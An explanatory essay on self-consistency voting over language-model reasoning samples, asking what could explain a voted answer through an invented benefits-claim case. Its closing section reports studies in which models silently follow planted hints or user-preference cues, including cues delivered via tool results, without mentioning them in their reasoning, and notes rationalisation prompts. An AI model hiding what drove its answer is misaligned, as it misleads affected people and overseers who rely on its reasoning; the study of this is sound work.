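# What explains an answer chosen by voting over many reasoning samples

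## How does a system vote over its own reasoning, and what would explain the result?

In self-consistency, a program runs a large language model many times on the same question and returns the most common final answer. The model writes out its reasoning afresh in each run. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. It needs no extra training, and on problems with one right answer it is usually more accurate than a single run.

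Voting also makes it harder to explain why a model gave a particular answer. When a model runs once, a reader can at least look at the reasoning printed above the answer, though that reasoning may not explain it. If the model runs forty times, there are forty pieces of reasoning, some of them for the losing answer, and the system chooses between the answers by counting them.

### Sampling and counting

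A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. As $T$ approaches zero, the top-scoring token gets all the probability, and the model writes the same text every time. Engineers call this greedy decoding. At $T=1$ the model's own probabilities are unchanged. Two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30% at $T=1$ have about 77% and 23% at $T=0.7$, and about 84% and 16% at $T=0.5$.

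At any temperature above zero, the program draws the next token at random with these probabilities. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different word near the start of a run can change the reasoning that follows and sometimes the answer. A sample is one such run, including its written reasoning and final answer.

Wang and colleagues set the temperature at 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, and for most models sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens. They used chain-of-thought prompting, so their prompts began with a few worked examples that wrote out the reasoning and ended with a sentence starting "The answer is". Most of the model's samples ended the same way, which made the answer easy to extract. For arithmetic, a small parser took the first number after those words. In one of their illustrations, the model calculates that a woman has 9 eggs left to sell at $2 each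 and ends the sample by giving the answer as $18. The parser keeps the 18 and discards the reasoning before it.

Suppose there are $m$ samples with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$. The system returns

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ equals 1 if sample $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of samples that gave $a$, and the arg max is the answer with the largest sum. Dividing an answer's sum by $m$ gives its vote share. Wang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but strictly it is a plurality vote, since an answer can win with 12 of 40 samples when there are many possible answers. The formula does not specify how to break ties.

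The best-known result is now dated, but it explains why the method spread. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, Google's PaLM model with 540 billion parameters scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. The idea was that a hard problem has several good routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to scatter over many wrong ones. Samples with correct reasoning should therefore agree on an answer more often than samples with faulty reasoning.

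The formula has no term for the reasoning, which matters for explaining the result. In Wang and colleagues' notation, each sample is a reasoning path $r_i$ followed by an answer $a_i$, and the path serves only to reach the answer. They also tried weighting each sample by the probability that the model assigned to its whole text. When they adjusted the weights for length, accuracy barely changed (74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain count), because the model rated nearly all its samples as about equally likely. Without the adjustment, accuracy fell to 59.9%. The plain count therefore did at least as well as both weighted versions, even though it ignores everything in each sample except the answer.

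A second view of the vote is statistical. For a fixed prompt and fixed settings, the model has some probability of ending at each possible answer, and these probabilities make up its answer distribution. They can't be calculated directly, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of every piece of reasoning the model might write. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the vote as a Monte Carlo estimate of the distribution (an estimate from random draws). As the number of samples grows, the vote shares approach the underlying probabilities, and the winning answer settles on the one the model is most likely to give.

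They add that temperature changes the distribution the samples are estimating, as well as the noise in the estimate. In their tests on maths problems, raising the temperature made single samples less accurate but the vote more accurate once there were enough samples, often with the best result near $T=1$. With few samples, lower temperatures did better. A model therefore has a different answer distribution at each temperature, so any explanation based on "what the model tends to answer" has to include the settings.

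### Products that sample in parallel

Plain self-consistency works only where answers come from a fixed set, so a program can tell when two match. Two proofs or two legal memos almost never match word for word. This may be one reason companies describe their commercial systems as using something looser than a vote, though they publish few details.

OpenAI (2026), in the system card for GPT-5.5, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", meaning that several lines of computation run side by side on one question. For the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, developers can switch on a pro mode. OpenAI writes in its developer guide that this mode "aggregates the model work performed to produce the final answer", and that it takes longer and uses more tokens. Aggregating might mean counting answers, but it might equally mean that a model picks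 the best of several attempts or writes a new answer from several drafts. OpenAI's description of the mode does not specify which, and it does not mention parallel runs.

The consumer version is no better documented. GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT runs on the Astra model and comes with eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, according to OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*. OpenAI's launch post of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, has one sentence on which plans include the Pro version and no explanation of how it works.

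Google has said a little more about its Deep Think modes. It credits the benchmark scores of Gemini 3 Deep Think to "advanced parallel reasoning to explore multiple hypotheses simultaneously". The team behind the earlier 2.5 version, quoted in TechRepublic's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Is Google’s Most Advanced AI Model to Date*, wrote that the system generates many ideas at once, "even revising or combining different ideas over time", which is clearly more than tallying finished answers. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, Deep Think resembles earlier approaches such as self-consistency, except that Google also trained the model to make good use of its parallel paths. Google DeepMind's page on the February 2026 version, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, gives benchmark scores and customer stories, but not how many attempts the mode makes,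 how it settles on one answer, or how much of the reasoning a user sees.

OpenAI is specific on that last point. It does not show developers its models' raw reasoning. They can get a summary only by requesting one, and they can see how many reasoning tokens the model used because they are billed for them. A pro-mode customer therefore pays for all the work that went into an answer but cannot read that work.

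Most of what follows therefore concerns the plain vote. Every step is public, and anyone with access to a model can build it by sending the same question forty times and counting the replies. An answer that is hard to explain when the whole procedure is public is unlikely to be easier to explain when a company keeps the procedure secret.

### A benefits claim and nine samples

Take an invented case. A claimant qualifies for a benefit if and only if they are resident in the country and their income is below a set limit. Write $a$ for "the claimant is resident", $b$ for "the claimant's income is below the limit" and $c$ for "the claimant qualifies". The rule is then

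$$c \leftrightarrow (a \wedge b)$$

Suppose the file leaves room for doubt on both points because the claimant spent part of the year abroad and has irregular earnings. An agency gives the case to a model nine times at a non-zero temperature. The model applies the rule correctly in all nine samples, but it doesn't read the file the same way each time.

| Samples | Resident ($a$)? | Income below the limit ($b$)? | Answer: qualifies ($c$)? |
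|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes | Yes |
| 4, 5, 6 | yes | no | No |
| 7, 8, 9 | no | yes | No |

The parser collects nine final answers, three Yes and six No, so the system returns No with two thirds of the vote. Each sample is internally consistent, and its answer follows from its conclusions about residence and income.

In this case $a$ and $b$ are premises, the propositions on which the answer depends, and $c$ is the conclusion, the proposition that the premises settle by an agreed rule. The theory of judgment aggregation studies how to combine several parties' yes-or-no judgments on such logically connected propositions into one set of judgments for the group. The usual examples are a panel of judges who must decide whether there was a contract, whether the defendant broke it, and hence whether the defendant is liable, or a committee with a similar chain of questions.

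Treating nine samples as a panel of nine judges is an inference, and the likeness has limits. Judges differ in their training and blind spots, while the samples all come from one model and may share a mistake that nine people would not all make. A sample may also reach its answer without stating a view on every premise, which a judge writing an opinion could not easily do. Still, the formal results in judgment aggregation do not depend on who the voters are. They require a set of connected propositions, a consistent list of yes-or-no judgments from each voter and a rule for combining the lists. The nine samples supply the lists, so the results apply to them too.

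### What would count as an explanation

The claimant receives the No and asks why. An official, or a second program, writes back that the claimant is not resident and earns too much. The letter reads well, fits the rule, and would justify the No if it were true, but no sample reached both conclusions. Three found against the claimant on income alone, three on residence alone, and three found for the claimant on both.

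The letter is a plausible explanation, meaning that it sounds convincing to the person who reads it. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output. An explanation can be both, and people hope it will be, but sounding convincing doesn't make it faithful. A faithful explanation can also be unconvincing. If the model had leaned towards No because of the claimant's surname, a faithful explanation would have to include that, which would do more to overturn the decision than to defend it.

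A voted answer is produced in two stages. First, the model turns the prompt into nine pieces of reasoning and nine final answers. Then the program counts the answers. The reasoning can affect the result only in the first stage. If someone replaced all nine pieces of reasoning with gibberish after the model had finished, but left the final answers alone, the result would still be No by 6 to 3. A full explanation therefore has to cover both why the individual samples came out as they did and how the program chose between Yes and No.

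A cause of an answer is part of how it came about, while a justification is a reason to think it is right. In the benefits case, the rule justifies a No only if at least one of $a$ and $b$ is false. If the claimant lives abroad, that fact justifies the No even if no sample mentioned it. The 6-to-3 count caused the No, but it is not part of the eligibility rule, and the claimant could not contest it with a lease or a payslip. The count may still be some evidence that the No is correct, if the model is usually right when most of its samples agree, but that would be a reason to trust the system rather than a reason why this person does not qualify.

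People who ask for an explanation of a decision commonly want both things in one account: the considerations that actually moved the decision-maker, which are also the ones that support the result. The reasoning printed above a single run at least looks like such an account, even though a written chain can leave out what really drove the answer. A voted answer does not come with anything that looks like one. The agency could offer the claimant four things instead:

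1. The count: the system returned No because six of the nine samples answered No.
2. One sample's reasoning: the agency hands over what a single sample on the winning side wrote, for example sample 4, which found the claimant resident but the income too high.
3. Merged reasons: a person or a program combines the reasons stated in many samples into one account and presents that as the ground for the No.
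4. The answer distribution: the system returned No because the model, with this prompt and at this temperature, was more likely to answer No than Yes.

Merged reasons are probably closest to what the claimant had in mind, since they would cover residence and income and reflect the whole vote. They are also the most exposed to the problems studied in judgment aggregation, because the majority views on the premises may not support the majority conclusion.

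## What does the vote count explain?

Suppose the agency tells the claimant that the system returned No because six of nine samples answered No. This explains the last step exactly, and anyone can test it by changing the votes. Changing one No to Yes makes the count 5 to 4, so the result is still No, but changing two makes the system return Yes. Few explanations of a language model's output can be checked so completely.

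But the count explains only that step. It would still be 6 to 3 whether the six No samples had all found the income too high, misread the same date, or reacted to the claimant's surname. The claimant would have different grounds for appeal in each case, and couldn't tell from the count which to use.

Besides the answer, the vote count gives the margin. A margin of 6 to 3 helps show how much any single sample mattered and whether a second run would give the same answer. It is harder to tell whether the margin also indicates that the answer is right.

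### How much did each sample matter?

A common test for a cause is whether the result would have been different without it. None of the six No samples passes this test, because No would still have won 5 to 4 if any one of them had changed to Yes. It is odd to conclude that none of them caused the result, since only those six votes produced it.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, get round the problem by letting other votes change too. Roughly, a vote is a cause of the result if the result would depend on it after some change in the other votes. They then grade the causes. If $k$ is the smallest number of other votes that must change before this one becomes decisive, its degree of responsibility is

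$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

A vote that is not a cause gets 0. Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the result is 11–0, a given vote becomes decisive only after five other voters switch and make it 6–5, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is already 6–5, $k$ is 0, so each of the six voters who chose the winner has a degree of 1 and the other five get 0.

In the benefits case, sample 4 becomes decisive only if one other No changes to Yes, making the count 5 to 4. So $k=1$ and its degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same is true of the other five No samples, and the three Yes samples get 0. These values measure how close each vote came to deciding the result. They are not shares of the credit, since the six halves add up to 3 rather than 1.

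With more than two possible answers, the winner's vote share is not enough to calculate each winning sample's degree. Suppose an answer wins with 12 of 40 samples. If the runner-up has 11, switching one sample from the winner to the runner-up changes the result, so each winning sample has a degree of 1. If the runner-up has 5, three other winning samples must switch before one more switch changes the result, so the degree is 1/4. An agency that reports the winner's count should therefore also report the losing answers' votes.

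A single sample seldom decides the vote. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) drew seven samples from GPT-4o mini on each of 190 hard competition maths problems, in each of three runs. Of the 570 resulting votes, 59 (about one in ten) had a margin of one. Shu scored each sample only as right or wrong, which groups all the wrong answers together, so counting the votes for each distinct answer would give a somewhat different figure.

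Chockler and Halpern define responsibility only in a causal sense, deliberately ignoring the intentions and alternative courses of action that a moral judgment would need to consider. The measure also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern (2014) points out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that smoking cannot be identified as a cause of lung cancer in a model that has no variable for smoking. Likewise, residence and income cannot be identified as causes in a model of the benefits case that contains only nine votes and a result.

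We could also add each sample's findings as variables. If sample 4 voted No because it found the income too high, then that finding also has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, as does the adverse finding in each of the other five No samples. This inference from the definition holds only if the findings a sample wrote down determined its vote, which we can't tell from the vote count.

### The same file, run again

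The six and the three come from one particular set of nine samples. Because the program draws tokens at random, another nine could split differently. Suppose that with this file and these settings the model's probability of answering No is 0.55. The system returns No whenever at least five of the nine samples do, and the probability of that is

$$\sum_{j=5}^{9} \binom{9}{j}\, 0.55^{\,j}\, 0.45^{\,9-j} \approx 0.62$$

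About 62% of reruns return No and 38% return Yes. If the agency processed two identical files separately, it would reach opposite decisions about 47% of the time. The explanation "six of nine samples answered No" would still be true of the run that produced it, but the refusal would be partly due to luck.

More samples reduce the luck. With the same probability of 0.55, the system returns No in about 84% of runs with 101 samples and in more than 99.9% with 1,001. The standard error of a vote share, which is the typical size of its random error, shows how slowly this happens. If $\hat p$ is the vote share and $m$ the number of samples, the standard error is approximately

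$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{m}}$$

If six out of nine samples agree, the vote share is 67%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. With 40 samples and the same share, the standard error would be about 7 points, and halving that would take 160 samples.

The formula is rough for so few samples, but a direct calculation supports the same conclusion. A model that is slightly more likely to answer Yes, with a 0.45 probability of No, would still give six or more Nos in about 17% of nine-sample votes. A count of 6 to 3 is therefore fairly weak evidence even of which answer the model tends to give.

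These calculations treat the samples as independent draws for a fixed prompt, which seems safe. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates the dependence between attempts at the same problem to be close to zero. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) makes the same assumption for 13 open models and predicts the models' voting accuracy to within half a percentage point on average.

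### When is agreement a reason to believe the answer?

Nothing so far bears on whether the claimant qualifies. Many people would still take agreement among nine samples as a sign that the samples are right, and a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 supports them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its modern form. The theorem applies when a group decides between two alternatives by majority vote, each voter has the same probability $p > 1/2$ of being right, and whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether any other is. The probability that the majority is right then grows with group size (counting odd sizes only) and approaches 1.

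The arithmetic is the same as for the reruns, with "right" in place of "No". It also means that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter is right 45% of the time, the majority is right 38% of the time with nine voters and 16% of the time with 101.

When mistakes scatter over many wrong answers, the right answer can win the vote even if most samples are wrong. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the right answer wins although the model gives it only 30% of the time. This can't happen with a yes-or-no benefits decision, because all the wrong samples give the same answer.

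Nine samples from one model may not meet Condorcet's independence condition, even though the program draws each sample separately and no sample has access to another. Votes that do not influence each other can still be wrong together. For example, two jurors who never speak will both tend to err if they hear the same convincing liar. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1.

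All nine samples are generated from the same file. If the file contains a wrong income statement, a thousand samples would be generated from the same wrong statement. Unlike human jurors, the samples also share a single model. If that model has learned a wrong definition of residence, every sample starts with it.

This is consistent with the earlier assumption that samples are independent. For a fixed question, the samples are like tosses of one biased coin, but nobody knows in advance whether the bias favours the right answer or a wrong one. Drawing more samples only shows more clearly which answer the model favours. Since a large enough vote returns the model's most likely answer, Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that the chance of an error goes to zero if that answer is right and to one if it is wrong. With enough samples, a voting system's accuracy equals the fraction of questions on which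 the model's most common answer is correct, a limit that Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

Some papers express the shared errors as a discount on the number of votes. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples, measured across many questions, then $n$ samples are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 votes. The number is easy to misread. Bay and Yearick derive the same formula as a limit on how precisely samples can measure a model's average accuracy, and they keep it apart from the question of which answer wins. On a question where the model leans the wrong way, even 2.6 truly independent votes would more often than not be wrong.

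Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest replacement for Condorcet's jury theorem. It shows that, under more defensible premises, large groups are more accurate than small ones but still fallible. The main premise is that cases in which voters lean toward the right answer are at least as common as cases in which they lean equally strongly toward a wrong one. Whether this holds for a model reading benefits files is an empirical question that the vote count from one file cannot settle.

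### How often do samples share an error?

Several studies from 2026 measured this, mostly on exam questions with known answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) has the cleanest design. Althoubi ran the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model family, with reasoning mode on and off. Each model's weights are identical in both modes, so any difference comes from the reasoning. The tests covered five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. Including four other models for comparison, the study collected 74,944 samples.

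The main measure is the chance that two wrong samples on the same problem give the same wrong answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, that chance is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If five wrong samples split 3 to 2 between two wrong answers, 8 of the 20 ordered pairs agree, so $C = 8/20 = 0.4$. Turning reasoning on raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500 (competition maths problems) and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options each). If wrong samples on GPQA Diamond picked at random among the three wrong options, two of them would agree only a third of the time.

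A model also makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so the effect could have arisen because the two modes failed on different problems. To rule this out, Althoubi compared only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. This left nine usable comparisons, and the effect appeared in all nine.

Overall, voting did not work worse for reasoning models, because reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. These are the problems where the spread of wrong answers matters, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Both effects still matter when reading a vote count, because wrong answers are rarer with reasoning on, but the wrong samples that remain are more likely to agree with each other.

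Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared the accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote over 64 samples on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, using two small models without a reasoning mode. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

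Both can be true because the gains are larger than the losses. Suppose a model picks the right option 20% of the time and one wrong option 50% of the time. A large vote lowers its accuracy from 20% to almost nothing, a loss of 20 points. If it picks the right option 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time, the vote raises its accuracy from 40% to almost 100%. One such gain offsets three such losses. An agency that looks only at its average would see a small improvement, while most individual cases of this kind had become harder to win on a rerun. Adding samples to remove the luck from a decision also makes wrong decisions stable.

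Large majorities were also unreliable. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its samples agreed least. Llama was barely better than guessing on this benchmark, so the Qwen results are more informative. Bahuguna has no explanation for why agreement predicted accuracy so poorly.

On a held-out set of questions, Bahuguna also found that Qwen was typically nearly certain of its answer even in samples that disagreed with the winning one, giving its own option odds of hundreds of millions to one over the nearest alternative at the moment of writing it. So a 6 to 3 count could come from nine samples in which the model was nearly certain by the time it wrote an answer, and need not mean that it was two-thirds sure each time.

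*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar pattern in larger models. The study used 265,000 samples, 50 per question, which 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA question, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. For a smaller model from the same family, prompted to reason step by step, the answer was wrong 28% of the time at that level of agreement. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record exact model versions. However, Ding repeated part of the comparison under controlled conditions and again found that GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did, without being more accurate.

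These are small or older models. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes can still be consistent. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. Of the errors, 60% came on questions where the model gave the same answer to at least 80% of the question's rewordings.

Using different models does not necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The best model is a demanding comparison, since an agency would first have to find out which one it was, but the agreement among the wrong models is striking in a field close to the benefits case.

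### Where voting earns its place

Voting is still a reasonable way to choose an answer. The method became popular because it raised scores on grade-school maths by almost 18 points, and *Model Capability Dominates*, which is otherwise sceptical, calls majority voting the standard approach in competition mathematics. Althoubi found that when a model got most of its samples right, voting turned the result into a wrong answer in at most 0.2% of cases. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors that occurred with a single sample.

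The plain count is also hard to improve on. Althoubi tried weighting the votes by various signs of confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than counting. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, found a better weighting, but it takes more computation. They cut off each sample's reasoning three quarters of the way through and had the model finish it again. Samples with correct answers reached the same answer again more often than samples with wrong ones, so votes weighted this way can sometimes select a right answer that most samples missed. An agency that used such a scheme would have to report the weights and how it got them, because a simple count would no longer explain its result.

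Agreement between separate samples is also better evidence that an answer is right than repetition within one sample. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) interrupted a model at regular intervals as it worked on maths problems and asked for its current answer. When three answers in a row first agreed, they were right only 50.5% of the time, while the model's final answers were right 90.7% of the time. The repeated answers all came from one line of reasoning, whereas a vote over separate samples can at least outweigh a mistake in any one of them.

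How well agreement predicts a correct answer depends a good deal on the type of question. In Ding's data, agreement was a better guide on AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness (where 1 is a perfect match) was between 0.31 and 0.59 on AIME and between 0.20 and 0.38 on GPQA. Samples are much less likely to agree on a wrong answer by chance when there are a thousand possible answers than when there are four.

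It may also matter whether the model reasons before it answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič mostly had their models give the answer first and a short rationale afterwards. On grade-school maths, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time and at least one of thirty samples was right 54.4% of the time, but voting closed almost none of that gap. With little reasoning before the answer, the samples probably had few different ways to reach it.

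Agreement among the samples is less informative in the benefits case because there are only two possible answers and every sample depends on the same file. The agency could still measure how reliable its vote counts are by running the system on old files whose correct outcome has since been settled on appeal, and recording how often a 6 to 3 refusal was right. If 70% of those refusals were right, the agency could print that figure next to the count to help the claimant decide whether to appeal.

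## Can the reasoning of one winning sample stand for the whole vote?

The claimant can't tell from the vote count what was wrong with the claim, so the agency will want to send some reasoning with it. The obvious source is a sample that voted No. The reasoning in sample 4, that the claimant is resident but over the income limit, is a complete argument in ordinary words for the system's answer.

### How a text ends up beside the answer

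The simplest method is to show any sample that gave the winning answer. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) used a plain vote for comparison, and returned the earliest response among those whose answer had the most votes. In the benefits case, this rule would pick sample 4. If the program had drawn the same nine samples in another order, the rule could have picked sample 7, which gives a different reason.

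Other programs score the samples and show the one with the highest score. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Aware Self-Consistency*, trained a small classifier that uses surface features, such as the number of steps and the words that neighbouring steps share, to predict whether a sample's answer is right. Their program stops sampling once it has enough high-scoring samples, adds up the scores behind each answer, and returns the winning answer with its highest-scoring reasoning. With GPT-4 on maths problems, it needed fewer than five samples on average to match the accuracy of a plain vote over forty. The scores weight the votes, so features of the text such as its length affect the result, and a full explanation would have to include them.

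Wan and colleagues call the selected reasoning more faithful, but they did not test whether it had produced the answer. On 200 questions, human raters gave it 4.7 out of 5, against 4.0 for a random sample with the correct answer, and it was also closer to reference solutions the researchers had prepared. These results are evidence that the selected text is better, but a better text can also be less typical of the samples. If five samples that answered No misread a date and a sixth reached No by sound reasoning, a program that shows the best argument would hide the mistake that led to most of the votes.

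Chen and colleagues introduced Universal Self-Consistency, which puts all the responses into one prompt and asks a model to select the most consistent one. The method also works for essays and summaries. With eight responses from Google's PaLM 2-L, it scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% for choosing the most common answer. The model sometimes picked a response whose answer wasn't the most common, and its picks matched the most common answer less often with sixteen responses than with eight.

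In those cases the model chose the answer without a vote, so an explanation has to cover why it chose that response. There may be little evidence of its reasons. In a programming example from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), the model named its choice without comparing the responses step by step. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) still has a model choose when the answers don't form a fixed set, and counts votes when they do.

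A model can also write a new text after the vote. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) contains a prompt that could be used for this. The model receives several reasoning paths that reached the same correct answer, keeps only the key facts that most of them used, and writes one refined version. Text written after the vote can't have helped to produce the answer, because the count had already settled it. This is also close to rationalisation. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) deliberately created examples of after-the-fact reasoning by giving a model the correct answer and asking for "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning that leads to this answer".

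If the model read the samples before answering, they could influence its answer, which a summary written after a vote can't do. For example, in a puzzle-solving system that Moghe and Chin (2026) describe in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, several agents write notes on a pattern, and another agent reads all the notes before writing the program that computes the answer.

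### Taking the displayed sample away

Without sample 4, No still wins 5 to 3, so the answer doesn't depend on that sample. One would expect it to if sample 4's reasoning explained the answer. Deleting one winning sample matters only when the margin is a single vote, because the deletion then leaves a tie. About one in ten of Shu's votes were that close.

Sample 4 is still relevant, but the other five No samples have the same degree of responsibility, so the vote gives no reason to show sample 4 rather than one of them. Under a plain count, the program picked sample 4 either by chance or because it came early or read well, and none of these affected the answer.

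Deleting a group of samples can change the answer. Suppose the agency deletes samples 4, 5 and 6, which all found the income too high. The vote is then tied 3 to 3, and Chen and colleagues' rule would return Yes because sample 1 comes first. So the income finding did affect the answer, but only because three samples shared it. A claimant who reads only sample 4 can't tell whether other samples shared its reasoning.

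### When the winning samples disagree

Samples 7, 8 and 9 also voted No, but they contradict sample 4 on both premises. They found the income low enough and the claimant not resident. If the agency sends out sample 4 as the reasoning behind the decision, the claimant will read that residence is not in dispute, although half of the No votes depended on the claimant not being resident.

How much this matters to the claimant depends on how the votes split. Suppose the claimant appeals with payslips that prove a low income, and the agency draws nine new samples that differ from the old ones only in accepting this proof. Samples 4, 5 and 6 now answer Yes, so the claimant wins 6 to 3. Sample 4's reasoning explained only part of the original vote, but it contained an objection worth answering.

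In a variant of the original split, three samples still find for the claimant, but only sample 4 objects to the income, and the other five No samples object to residence. A program that shows a random winning sample would show sample 4 one time in six. If it does and the claimant then proves the income, sample 4 changes to Yes, but the answer is still No, by 5 to 4. The next letter will probably refuse the claim for non-residence, even though residence was conceded in the first letter.

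Better selection would not necessarily prevent this. One feature Wan and colleagues use is how much vocabulary a sample shares with earlier ones, but "the claimant is resident" and "the claimant is not resident" share almost all their words. The prompt in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* would do no better with the six original No samples. Three object to income and three to residence, so neither objection has a majority, and the summary would have to leave out both.

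A careful summariser could instead write that all six samples found that the claimant failed at least one condition. That would be accurate, but under the eligibility rule, failing at least one condition means the same as not qualifying, so the summary would only restate the answer to the claimant.

The problem is milder in mathematics. One sample may solve a problem with algebra and another with geometry. If both solutions are valid, they can't contradict each other, and either one proves the answer. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* relies on the idea that correct paths tend to pass through the same few facts. But an agency doesn't know which of its samples are correct, and wrong samples can reach the same answer through different mistakes.

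### Does the text explain even its own sample?

If all nine samples had found the income too high, sample 4 would represent the others well, but its text might still be wrong about why the model answered No. Researchers test for this mainly by adding something to the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, or by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test with planted hints. They suggested a wrong answer in the prompt, or reordered the options of a multiple-choice question, and found that this could change a model's answers without any sign of it in the written reasoning, according to Mehta's *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026). A different Chen and colleagues (2025) later tried hints on models trained to reason at length, and those models also rarely mentioned the hints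 that had influenced them, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026).

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, ran a much larger test on 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. They wrote 5,000 prompts containing a clue to the user's views or expertise. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the clue points to the user's politics. Each clue is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model must infer the preference. It appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a fetched document.

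A judge model read the reasoning without the answer and recorded whether it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. In a separate pass, it read the answer without the reasoning and recorded whether it took the side that the clue favoured. If $f$ is the share of answers that follow the clue, and $v$ is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, then the share that follow it silently is

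$$f\,(1-v)$$

If half the answers follow the clue and 40% of those record the decision, 30% of all answers follow it silently.

Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the clue, depending on how it arrived. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. A second judge model gave higher recording rates for every model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the main pattern held. Some answers may have matched the clue by coincidence, though Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the clue.

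A benefits file resembles their hardest condition because it consists of raw documents that a program may retrieve. Suppose a caseworker's note in the file hints that the claimant is dishonest. Suppose also that the note raises the probability of a No from 0.4 to 0.6 in every sample, but no sample's reasoning mentions it. The probability that a nine-sample vote returns No then rises from about 0.27 to about 0.73. These numbers are invented, but voting can enlarge the effect of a hidden influence in this way, and the claimant would not discover the influence even by reading all nine samples.

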